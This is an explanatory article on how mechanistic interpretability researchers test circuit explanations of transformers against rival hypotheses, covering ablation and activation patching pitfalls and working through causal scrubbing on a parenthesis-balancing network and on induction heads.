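# Testing circuit explanations of neural networks against rival hypotheses

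## What a circuit claim asserts and how it can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside neural networks. They often explain a behaviour, such as recalling a fact, by identifying a circuit, which is the subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces it. A circuit explanation names those components and describes what each one computes. Researchers hope to use such explanations to predict and correct what AI systems do, so it matters whether they are true. That is hard to establish because several explanations can fit the same experimental results. To test one, researchers compare it with the others, which are its rival hypotheses.

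### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for example, a language model answers "Rome". The transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions, for example from "Colosseum" to "in". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position. Both kinds of component add their output to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus the sum of everything the components have added since (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Because the stream is a sum, researchers can talk about one component's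 contribution to it.

A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a particular input. A head has one activation on "The Colosseum is in" and a different one on "The Louvre is in".

At the end, the network turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token it could output next. The usual measure of behaviour is a logit difference, here logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). It equals the logarithm of the odds, ln[p(Rome)/p(Paris)], so a difference of 4 means the network gives "Rome" about 55 times the probability of "Paris". If a component only makes city names in general more likely, it raises both logits and its effect cancels out in the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when several measures give different results.

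### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its activation so that it no longer carries information about the current input. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation), the component's average activation over a dataset (mean ablation), or its activation on another, randomly chosen input (resampling ablation). If the preference for "Rome" then falls sharply, the component looks important.

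Activation patching gives the experimenter more control. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt and replaces an activation with one from a run on a second prompt. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. If the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in", using "The Louvre is in" as the second changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence form. With "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and the language changes, so the experiment traces different components.

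The copying can go in two directions. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run shows which replacements break the answer "Rome", and so which activations were necessary. Copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run shows which ones restore "Rome", and so which are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If the output needs both component A and component B, breaking either one breaks the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still wrong. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which teaches the method to non-experts, offers the simpler rule that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else. That rule is wrong about A when the output needs both components and only A is restored.

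Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers usually measure it by how much of the behaviour remains after interventions that should leave it unchanged if the explanation is right. Barez and colleagues give two scores. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance with the circuit ablated to the intact network's performance. Sufficiency is the ratio of performance with everything outside the circuit ablated to the intact network's performance. If the intact logit difference is 4, and it falls to 1 without the circuit and to 3 with only the circuit, both scores are 0.75. Barez and colleagues report that real circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, leaving 20–40% that other explanations might account for.

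### Location, function and completeness

Suppose a team reports a circuit for the Colosseum prompt in which one MLP layer looks up the city and one attention head carries it to the last position. The team is claiming that these two components matter (location), that they compute what the team describes (function), and that nothing else matters (completeness). Any of these three claims can be false even when the plots look right.

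A claim about location can be wrong because the replacement value does damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where later layers lose information they needed, from spoofing, where the replacement misleads those layers, for instance by making the network treat the Colosseum prompt as a different prompt. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from another uninformative replacement must be spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the name-completion task (finishing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary"). For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7%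 as much as resampling ablation. A component can therefore show a large ablation effect even when the network barely uses its information.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can make damage to the network look like partial recovery. Suppose the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit is +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If a patch into the Louvre run damages the network so that it no longer favours either city, the difference is 0. On the usual scale, that counts as recovering half of the behaviour. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal the damage.

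Such choices can decide the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the method of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the results of many defensible analyses of one model on one task. The most common conclusion, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in components spread across the early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, placed it in a few components in the late layers.

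Function is harder to check than location, because two prompts usually differ in several ways at once. The Louvre and the Colosseum, for example, are in different cities and different countries. When the imaginary team copies the head's activation from the Louvre run, the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This would happen if the head carries the city, but also if it carries only the country and later layers supply the capital. A patch from "The Leaning Tower is in" would distinguish the two hypotheses, because the answer should become "Pisa" if the head carries the city and stay "Rome" if it carries only the country. This is a discriminating intervention, one for which two rival hypotheses predict different results.

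A circuit can appear complete while leaving out backup components. Suppose a second head, outside the proposed circuit, supplies the city only when the first head is disabled. Ablating everything outside the circuit leaves "Rome" intact, so the test misses the second head. Researchers have found such backup heads in the name-completion circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect between whole layers, with one attention layer compensating after another was ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so an ablation plot may show only the remaining 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation for single heads across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

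Compensation after an ablation may mean that a new component starts supporting the answer, or that a component already opposing it does so less. A rise in the answer's score after the ablation is compatible with both. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair is of the second kind: some heads lower the answer's score in the undamaged model, and lower it less when the ablation removes what they were counteracting.

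### Choosing the story after the results

The cases above share a mistake, premature story-fitting. Researchers choose an account after seeing the results, then read later results as support for it even though a rival account predicts them too. Careful researchers acting in good faith can make this mistake, because each new experiment does agree with their account. But however many such experiments they run, the results don't help them choose between the two accounts.

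An attention pattern shows how strongly a head draws on each earlier position, which can suggest an explanation of what the head does. Given "All's fair in love and", layer 10, head 7 of GPT-2 small draws heavily on "love". The obvious explanation is that the head copies, finding an earlier word and proposing it again. More prompts seem to confirm this, since the head keeps attending to words that earlier layers already predict will come next. Ablating the head changes the output, as it would if the head copied. A measure such as KL divergence would rise as the copying explanation predicts, but it registers any change in the output probabilities, regardless of direction.

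The story is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that the head lowers the score of the word it attends to, which helps the network avoid "love and love" and reach "war". The attention plot can't distinguish the two accounts because it doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers that score. They read the head's effect from its weights and found that, for 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten the head suppressed most. They also tested the rival explanation that the head only matches similar vectors, and the comparison counted against it. When they deleted everything the head does except the suppression mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text remained, which is a strong result for one component but leaves nearly a quarter of the effect unexplained.

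Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence narrows the possibilities to a class of hypotheses that the experiments so far cannot distinguish, and that more experiments of the same type will not shrink this class. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. On this view, ablating a circuit shows that this particular ablation affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but does not yet show that the behaviour has a unique location.

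In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking out objects such as documents and business cards. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in the network's activation space, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron had a special role, since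 the annotators found patterns about as often for random directions.

### The demand for falsifiable hypotheses

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field relied on intuition and lacked specific hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They partly blamed the appeal of pictures, which can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the pictures show anything real. One of their examples was saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a network's decision. Other researchers had found that many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after they randomized the network's parameters. The maps looked sensible because they traced edges, which people find meaningful.

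To address this, they ranked hypotheses about neurons that each respond to one feature, such as curves. The lowest states that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no result could contradict. A higher one predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. Only the highest is paired with a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, and specifies what each account predicts. If the rival is right, removing a combined direction should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

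Six years later Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, measured the field against this standard and found partial improvement. They judge that work that intervenes on a network's internals does better than the earlier heatmaps, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But the features that researchers intervene on often affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and appear to do the same job as other features. Their example is a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. The training data can't show whether a neuron associated with masculine word forms responds to doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or to men, which would not.

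Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family meets all three criteria, and attention maps meet none. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they bear on circuit claims only indirectly because circuits are not among the four families. The objection about competing features, though, applies fully to circuits.

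### What makes a test severe

A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A prediction can be falsifiable without providing a severe test. For example, "Ablating this head will lower the score for 'Rome'" is falsifiable, but if spoofing is common, many heads with no special role will pass.

A result multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If the Louvre patch has a 95% chance of producing "Paris" under both the city account and the country account, the ratio is 1, and seeing "Paris" leaves the odds unchanged, however often the team repeats the test. If the Leaning Tower patch has a 90% chance of producing "Pisa" under the city account and a 10% chance under the country account, seeing "Pisa" multiplies the odds by nine in favor of the city account. Comparing a circuit with an equal number of randomly chosen components, as Barez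 and colleagues recommend, works in the same way because it shows how easily a false claim would have passed. Causal scrubbing, which makes every activation swap that should be harmless under a hypothesis, also works this way to the extent that performance drops when the hypothesis is wrong.

The team also has to commit to a prediction before running the experiment, because the result can't refute an account that the team is free to adjust after seeing "Rome" or "Pisa". And a test is severe only against particular rivals. The Leaning Tower patch could refute the country account, but it can't distinguish the team's account from one in which the head carries the landmark's name and later layers look up the city, since the answer would be "Pisa" under both. Separating those two accounts takes a different experiment.

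## Causal scrubbing worked through on a parenthesis checker

Someone had to think of the rival explanation, and then of the Leaning Tower as a test case, to separate the city account from the country account. Causal scrubbing instead derives its experiments from the explanation under test. If a head carries only the city, its activation on "The Colosseum is in" should be interchangeable with its activation on any other prompt about Rome. If a component doesn't matter, swapping in its activation from any other prompt should not affect performance. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps together and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

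Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues described the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, wanted an equivalent of automated software tests, because interpretability researchers had mostly checked their explanations with improvised methods. The team tried the method on two small transformers, one that continues repeated text and one that checks whether parentheses balance. The parenthesis checker is the simpler case, but the test still revealed gaps in an explanation that the team had already worked out by other means.

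### Writing the explanation as two graphs

A causal scrubbing hypothesis has three parts. The network graph has a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. The interpretation graph is a short program that a person can read. The correspondence matches every node of the interpretation graph to a node of the network graph.

A toy network adapted from Redwood's example illustrates causal scrubbing. It receives three whole numbers, x1, x2 and x3, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, and outputs "true" if x1 > 3 or x2 > 3. Component A checks whether x1 > 3, B checks whether x2 > 3, C does something irrelevant with x3, and D turns their outputs into the answer. A, B and C each receive all three numbers, so the wiring doesn't show which number each one uses.

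The true hypothesis has an interpretation graph with three nodes besides the inputs. A′ is true when x1 > 3, B′ is true when x2 > 3, and D′ is true when A′ or B′ is true. The correspondence matches these nodes to A, B and D. Leaving out C means claiming that C doesn't matter, and leaving out the arrows from x2 and x3 into A means claiming that A depends only on x1.

Researchers may redraw the network graph as long as it still gives the same output for every input. With a transformer, they often split the residual stream into the contributions of its heads and layers, so that each can have its own place in the hypothesis.

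The correspondence does not specify how A's activation encodes "x1 > 3", which might be as one large number or as a pattern across hundreds of small ones. Causal scrubbing tests the weaker claim that two inputs are interchangeable for A whenever they give A′ the same value.

### The two kinds of permitted swap

Suppose the toy network is running on (5, 6, 7). A′ is true for both this input and (7, 0, 4), so under the true hypothesis the experimenter may replace A's activation with its activation on (7, 0, 4). Similarly, D′ is true for both (5, 6, 7) and (1, 6, 2), though for different reasons, so D's activation on (1, 6, 2) should also be a valid replacement. Both swaps are between inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

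The other kind of swap applies to whatever the hypothesis treats as unimportant. C can run on any input. The x2 and x3 that feed into A can come from any input too, because A is supposed to use only x1.

Redwood Research treats a hypothesis as forbidding certain swaps and allowing all others. A vague hypothesis is therefore very unlikely to fail the test. If someone proposes only that the whole network computes the right answer, there are no internal swaps to make, and the hypothesis passes perfectly. Each more detailed claim about what a component ignores permits more swaps, which give the hypothesis more chances to fail.

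### From the output back to the input

The algorithm makes as many permitted swaps as it can in every run. It works backwards:

1. Pick a random reference input and record its correct answer.
2. Start at the output and look at each component that feeds into it.
3. If the component is important under the hypothesis, pick a random new input that gives the matching interpretation node the same value. Then move to that component and treat the components that feed into it in the same way, using the new input as the one to match.
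4. If the component is unimportant, use its activation on a completely random input.
5. On reaching the network's inputs, compute forwards with the chosen values and compare the result with the correct answer for the reference input.

In one run under the true hypothesis, the reference input is (5, 1, 0), so the correct answer is "true". For D, the algorithm picks another input for which D′ is true, say (2, 6, 3). It then gives A an input that matches (2, 6, 3) on whether x1 > 3, such as one with x1 = 0, and gives B an input that matches it on whether x2 > 3, such as one with x2 = 4. C gets a random input. A outputs "false", B outputs "true", and D outputs "true", which is correct for (5, 1, 0) even though the values of x1 and x2 that A and B used came from other inputs.

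If a component feeds the output by two routes, it can receive a different input on each route, as though the network contained two copies of it. Unimportant components that feed the same node share one random input. Otherwise the score would depend on arbitrary choices about the graph, such as whether to draw an attention layer as one node or as several heads.

### Turning the result into a score

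Under the true hypothesis, the toy network stays 100% accurate however many runs the experimenter makes. A false hypothesis is that x2 is unimportant and the network only checks whether x1 > 3. To test it, the algorithm keeps A's answer the same as on the reference input but gives B a random x2.

For half of the reference inputs, x1 is above 3, so the correct answer is "true". A still outputs "true", so the network is always right. For the other half, A outputs "false" and the network's answer depends on B. The correct answer and the network's answer are each "true" half the time, but they are now independent, so they agree half the time. Overall accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

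That score seems high for a hypothesis that leaves out half of the mechanism, so it needs a baseline. Redwood shuffles the correct answers among the inputs and measures how often the intact network agrees with the shuffled answers. In the toy case, three quarters of the answers are "true", so a random pair agrees with probability (¾ × ¾) + (¼ × ¼) = 62.5%. The false hypothesis therefore recovers (75 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or one third, of the gap between the baseline and the intact network.

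For real networks, the team uses loss instead of accuracy. The loss on an input is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes are expensive. The percentage of loss recovered is

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss) × 100%,

where the scrubbed loss is the average loss after all the swaps. In the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, the team explains that the shuffled baseline is worse than a sensible guess by someone who knows nothing about the input. They chose it because they wanted to explain why the network makes the particular guesses it makes, and shuffling corresponds to having no explanation of that at all. The percentage can fall below 0 or rise above 100, and they recommend it for comparing hypotheses and not as a literal fraction of the behaviour explained.

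How far the score falls depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a hypothesis has the right structure but the wrong threshold for A, so that A′ is true when x1 > 4. It makes no errors on the 11/16 of inputs for which D′ is true. Among the other 5/16, one input in five has x1 = 4 and a correct answer of "true", and the swaps distribute A's activations on such inputs at random across the group. The network's answer then matches the correct one with probability (⅕ × ⅕) + (⅘ × ⅘) = 68%. Overall accuracy is 90%, and the hypothesis recovers 73% of the gap. Misplacing a threshold by one therefore lowers the score by about a quarter, compared with two thirds for ignoring x2.

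### Why the swaps use real activations

For an unimportant component, the swap is a resampling ablation. Earlier work more often set such activations to zero or to their average. Researchers who call a component unimportant mean that its activation holds no information the behaviour depends on. Later layers may still need the activation to have its usual size and spread, so replacing it with an enormous number could break the network. Redwood therefore uses an activation from a random input, which keeps the usual size and spread and loses only its connection to the current input.

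Zero and mean ablation change more than that. The average of many activations may not resemble any of them, so later layers receive a value unlike those they were trained on and respond unpredictably. The team imagines a model that estimates some quantity, and whose estimate happens to rise when an irrelevant module's output is replaced by its mean. Mean ablation would make this module look useful on data where the model already overestimates, because the error grows, and harmful on data where it underestimates, because the error shrinks.

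Their other example is a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3. The developers trained it with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random so that it learns to work without them. Normally the network computes its answer from M1 and M2. When M2 is off, the network uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

Setting M2 to zero, which is also its average in this example, recreates the dropout condition. M3 takes over, performance barely falls, and the false claim that M2 is unimportant passes the test. Resampling instead gives M2 a normal activation from a different input. M3 doesn't take over, the wrong information reaches the output, and performance drops as it should. The team concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but self-repair in real language models can hide a component's role in much the same way.

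Part of the performance drop that resampling causes comes from the spoofing that Li and Janson measured. This is a serious problem for ranking components by importance, but it matters less for testing a claim that a component is unimportant. If later layers don't use the activation's information about the input, swapping the activation can't cause spoofing, so a large drop still counts against the claim.

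### Three claims about the parenthesis checker

Redwood tested a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and classifies it as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". Its heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. About 26% of the randomly generated strings used for the test are balanced, and the network is right 99.99% of the time.

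A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The depth test requires that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from right to left. The string "())(" has two of each, so it passes the count test, but it fails the depth test at the rightmost character.

The team had studied this network before and believed that it ran roughly this procedure. They numbered layers and heads from 0, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer, and turned their account into three claims:

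- Claim 1: only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each check that the string passes the count test and begins with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 performs the depth test.
- Claim 2: heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on what the network has stored at the position of the first parenthesis. Head 0.0 writes the proportion of opening parentheses in the string there, and the initial encoding of that token shows whether it is an opening one.
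- Claim 3: head 2.1 draws on every position, and what matters at each one is whether the string fails the depth test there.

In one possible run under claim 1 alone, the reference string is "(())", which is balanced. Head 1.0 gets its activation from another string that begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "())(". Head 2.0 gets its activation from a different string of that kind. Head 2.1 gets its activation from a string that passes the depth test, such as "()))". Every other direct contribution to the output comes from a single random string. Both "())(" and "()))" are unbalanced, but if claim 1 is true the network should still answer "balanced", because each head's activation comes from a string that passes the test for that head.

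The results below come from 2,000 scrubbed runs for each hypothesis. They include some refinements that the team made along the way.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

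### Why the detailed claims scored lower

Claim 1 treats each of the three heads as a single unit. Head 2.1 and the layers before it all run on one string, so any mechanism that performs the depth test would pass. Under claim 3, the information at each position can come from a different string, provided the strings agree on the depth test at that position. The full hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding head 2.1, and the swaps are often several layers deep. An inaccuracy that had no effect when everything came from one string can now affect the result in many places.

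The depth test is especially vulnerable to this because a failure at one position is enough to make a string unbalanced. Suppose that at each of 40 positions there is a 5% chance that the network detects a sign of imbalance that the hypothesis leaves out. With 40 independent strings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The team saw this pattern in their first version of claim 3, which recovered 77%. The scrubbed network classified almost everything as unbalanced, and its average loss on balanced strings was 3.61, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 3%.

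They traced part of the problem to head 0.0. They had assumed that at each position this head computes the proportion of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string, but its attention pattern showed that it also gives some weight to earlier positions. Replacing the simple proportion with a weighted one raised the score from 77% to 84%.

No test of the network's answers could separate these two rival versions. The team proved that the weighted and unweighted depth tests agree on every string that passes the count test, and a string that fails the count test is unbalanced anyway, so both interpretation graphs classify every string correctly. They differ only in which strings they treat as equivalent inside the network, and so in which swaps they permit.

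Claim 1 went through a similar revision. In its first form, heads 1.0 and 2.0 performed only the count test, and the hypothesis recovered 88%. Adding the check for an opening parenthesis at the start raised the score to 93%. That check is redundant in a program that already has the count and depth tests, because a string that starts with a closing parenthesis always fails one of them, but the network seems to make it anyway. As the team noted, they could not have known from the 88% score that something was missing, and they found out only by trying the alternative.

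A comparison can also show that a good score is weaker evidence than it looks. With claim 2 added, the hypothesis still recovered 88% of the loss. To test whether heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0, the team gave head 0.0 a random string on those routes, as if it were irrelevant there, and this rival hypothesis recovered 84%. The evidence for head 0.0's role is therefore the four-point gap rather than the 88% alone, and the team judged that gap significant.

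### What the missing 28% revealed

Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably but not completely accurate, probably because the hypothesis either left out routes that information travelled along or described features that weren't quite the ones the network uses. The revisions to the depth test and the opening check dealt with the second problem.

There was also evidence that the hypothesis left out a route. Head 2.0 was supposed to be unaffected by the depth test, but a plot the team made before any scrubbing showed that it pushed the output towards "unbalanced" for about half of the strings that failed only that test. Head 1.1 may be the source, since it appears to detect some depth failures and write that information where head 2.0 can read it. Under claim 2 this route is unimportant, so the algorithm fills it with random information, which removes any contribution the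 route made to the network's performance.

Small inaccuracies in separate parts of the account also added up. The loss was 0.53 with claim 2 added, 0.68 with claim 3 added, and 1.22 with both, almost exactly the sum of the first two. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a much larger network one part at a time.

The 72% score is hard to interpret. Giving every string a 26% probability of being balanced, which is the proportion that are, would produce a loss of about 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. The scrubbed network's accuracy of 82% does beat the 74% from always answering "unbalanced", so the full hypothesis captures some of the network's behavior. The team replied to this criticism that the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each error adds a lot to the loss, and that rescaling its confidence would probably bring the loss below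 0.57. They also agreed that they should have reported the comparison. Differences in score between hypotheses tested on the same network are easier to trust than any single score.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a related test called an interchange intervention. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network and in the interpretation graph and checks whether the two give the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which they do. Causal scrubbing goes further in one respect, because it randomizes every component that the hypothesis leaves out, while an interchange intervention gives those components the original input. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, causal scrubbing never intervenes on the interpretation graph. It uses the graph only to find inputs that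 agree, so it never tests whether changing a component's value changes the answer in the predicted way. In the toy network, take the false hypothesis that A and B each carry the results of both comparisons, x1 > 3 and x2 > 3, and that D outputs "true" if either component carries a positive result. This hypothesis permits swaps only between inputs that agree on both comparisons. Those swaps don't change the network's output, so the hypothesis scores 100% under causal scrubbing. An interchange intervention can expose the error by copying A's activation from a run on (1, 6, 0) into a run on (1, 2, 0). The hypothesis predicts "true", but the network still outputs "false".

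## Induction heads and what a causal scrubbing score cannot rule out

The second network in *Causal Scrubbing* performs induction, a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Induction is the rule that if B followed A earlier in a text, B will probably follow the next A too. For example, "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so if a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", a model that applies the rule to "urs" will predict "ley".

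### The simple account

Induction heads are the attention heads that do this. Any attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more the head draws on the value from the same position as that key.

The simple account of induction needs two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the first "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. When the induction head in the second layer reaches the second "urs", the account makes three claims about it:

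- The query carries the current token, "urs", taken directly from the initial encoding.
- The key at each position carries the token before that position, and only the previous-token head supplies it.
- The value at each position carries the token at that position, again from the initial encoding.

The query then matches the key at the first "ley", and the head copies "ley" to the output.

### The test on a two-layer model

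Redwood Research tested this account in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. The team used attention patterns to identify two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, and one previous-token head, 0.0. They measured performance only on web text passages ending in a token after which induction tends to predict better than simple word-pair statistics. They did not check whether induction would help on each passage, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the network uses it.

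A score here can't be compared with a score of 72% on the parenthesis checker, because the scales are different. The intact network's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on a different passage chosen at random. The score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers, so 0% means the induction heads contribute nothing specific to the current text.

Tested separately, the value claim recovered 90%, the key claim 79% and the query claim 51%. Together they recovered 35%. The low query score suggests that much more than the current token determines where the heads attend. The team had asked some of the researchers who did the earlier work on induction heads to guess the combined score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they already expected the simple account to leave a lot out.

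### From 35% to 86%

The team revised the account four times. The table gives the percentage recovered when they scrubbed the inputs to the query, key or value alone, and then all three together.

| Account | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds typical first-layer attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Query and key use three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
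| Key first-layer heads left intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Three of those heads idealised | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The first revision added paths for the query and value. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, which changes the token's encoding in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to use the changed encoding. The added paths preserved that information, but the first-layer attention patterns still came from another passage, so the induction heads could not rely on how those patterns vary with context.

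The second revision let the query and key use the current token and the two before it, because an induction head might respond more strongly when "D" and "urs" both match than when only "urs" does. The team tried several sets of positions and kept the smallest that captured nearly all the effect.

The third dealt with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to earlier copies of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attended to every "Democratic" so far. Copies of a token have the same encoding in the first layer, so it makes no difference which one the head reads. But the copies are in different places in different passages, so an attention pattern taken from another passage makes the head attend to the wrong words. When the team left these heads and the previous-token head intact, the score reached 91%, but this explained very little about what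 the heads do.

In the last revision, the team claimed that the output the three heads contribute to the query is about what it would be if they attended only to the current token. The team kept this idealised output and randomised the difference between it and the real output. They also returned to the stricter account of the key, and the resulting score was 86%.

In an optional fifth step, they looked at cases where the previous-token head attends to a token other than the previous one. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". A crude rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical raised the score to 89%.

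### Whether the revisions were story-fitting

The team chose each revision after seeing the previous score, and each passage kept the same randomly chosen partner in every experiment. Fixed pairs make hypotheses easier to compare, but the team reported no check on passages that were not used in the revisions. Revising a hypothesis in response to results is common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes manual circuit discovery as a loop in which researchers hypothesise, intervene and refine until a small, stable circuit emerges, and notes that the process depends on subjective choices about what to test.

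A bigger concern is that the first three revisions all let the induction heads receive more information from the current passage. Doing so usually raises the score, even if the reason given for including the information is wrong. An account that let the heads receive all the information would score 100%. The rise from 35% to 91% is therefore good evidence that the simple account left out information the heads use, but weaker evidence for the team's explanations of what that information does.

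The drop from 91% to 86% is more informative, because the account became more specific and its score could have fallen by far more than five points. Most of the drop came from the key. The query, where the team had made the new claim about the three heads, accounted for one point.

Held-out passages would show whether the gains depended on the particular sample. That dependence is probably small with so few revisions, but it grows when researchers search through many components. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires held-out data even for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers choose the heads on one dataset, then have to show on another that ablating them does more damage than ablating random heads or others from the same layer. However, an account that is too loose will score well on new passages too, so held-out data can't expose it.

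A new prediction could test the three-token revision further. The revision implies that in a sequence of random tokens, the induction heads should attend more strongly to B if the tokens before the two As also match. If the team recorded the effect size they expected before running the test, a weak effect would count against the revision, and they couldn't keep the revision by opening another path.

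### False accounts that score well

Redwood Research warned that causal scrubbing can pass a hypothesis that is wrong or incomplete in important ways. This can happen when two features always occur together in the data. If every Italian landmark in a dataset is in Rome and every French one is in Paris, the hypothesis that a head carries the city permits the same swaps as the hypothesis that it carries the country, so both get the same score. Only a new prompt, such as one about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, can distinguish them. A very specific hypothesis can also pass without being tested. If no other input in the dataset shares the property it names, an input can only be swapped with itself.

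A hypothesis can also score higher by leaving out components that suppress the behaviour. Networks have such components because a rule like copying is sometimes wrong, as when it would predict "love and love", but they make predictions worse on prompts where copying is right. Suppose that on those prompts a copying head adds 3 to the logit difference, a suppressing head subtracts 1 and a third component adds 1, for a total of 3. If a hypothesis includes only the copying head, the test randomises the other two. If that removes their contributions, the logit difference is still 3, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score despite omitting two of the three components.

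Swapping activations independently can reduce a network's error. Suppose two components always make the same error, +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. In the intact network the errors add up to +2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If the hypothesis treats the components as unrelated, causal scrubbing draws their activations from different inputs. The errors then cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. The scrubbed network does better than the real one, which can hide damage from a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis.

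Averaging over inputs can hide mistakes even without noise. For example, a network's estimates might always be 2 too high, while one of its components correctly adds 1 for half of the inputs and subtracts 1 for the other half. Randomising that component to test the false claim that it is irrelevant leaves the error at 2 for half of the inputs, reduces it to 0 for a quarter and raises it to 4 for the other quarter. The average error is still 2, so the claim passes, although comparing the errors input by input would expose it.

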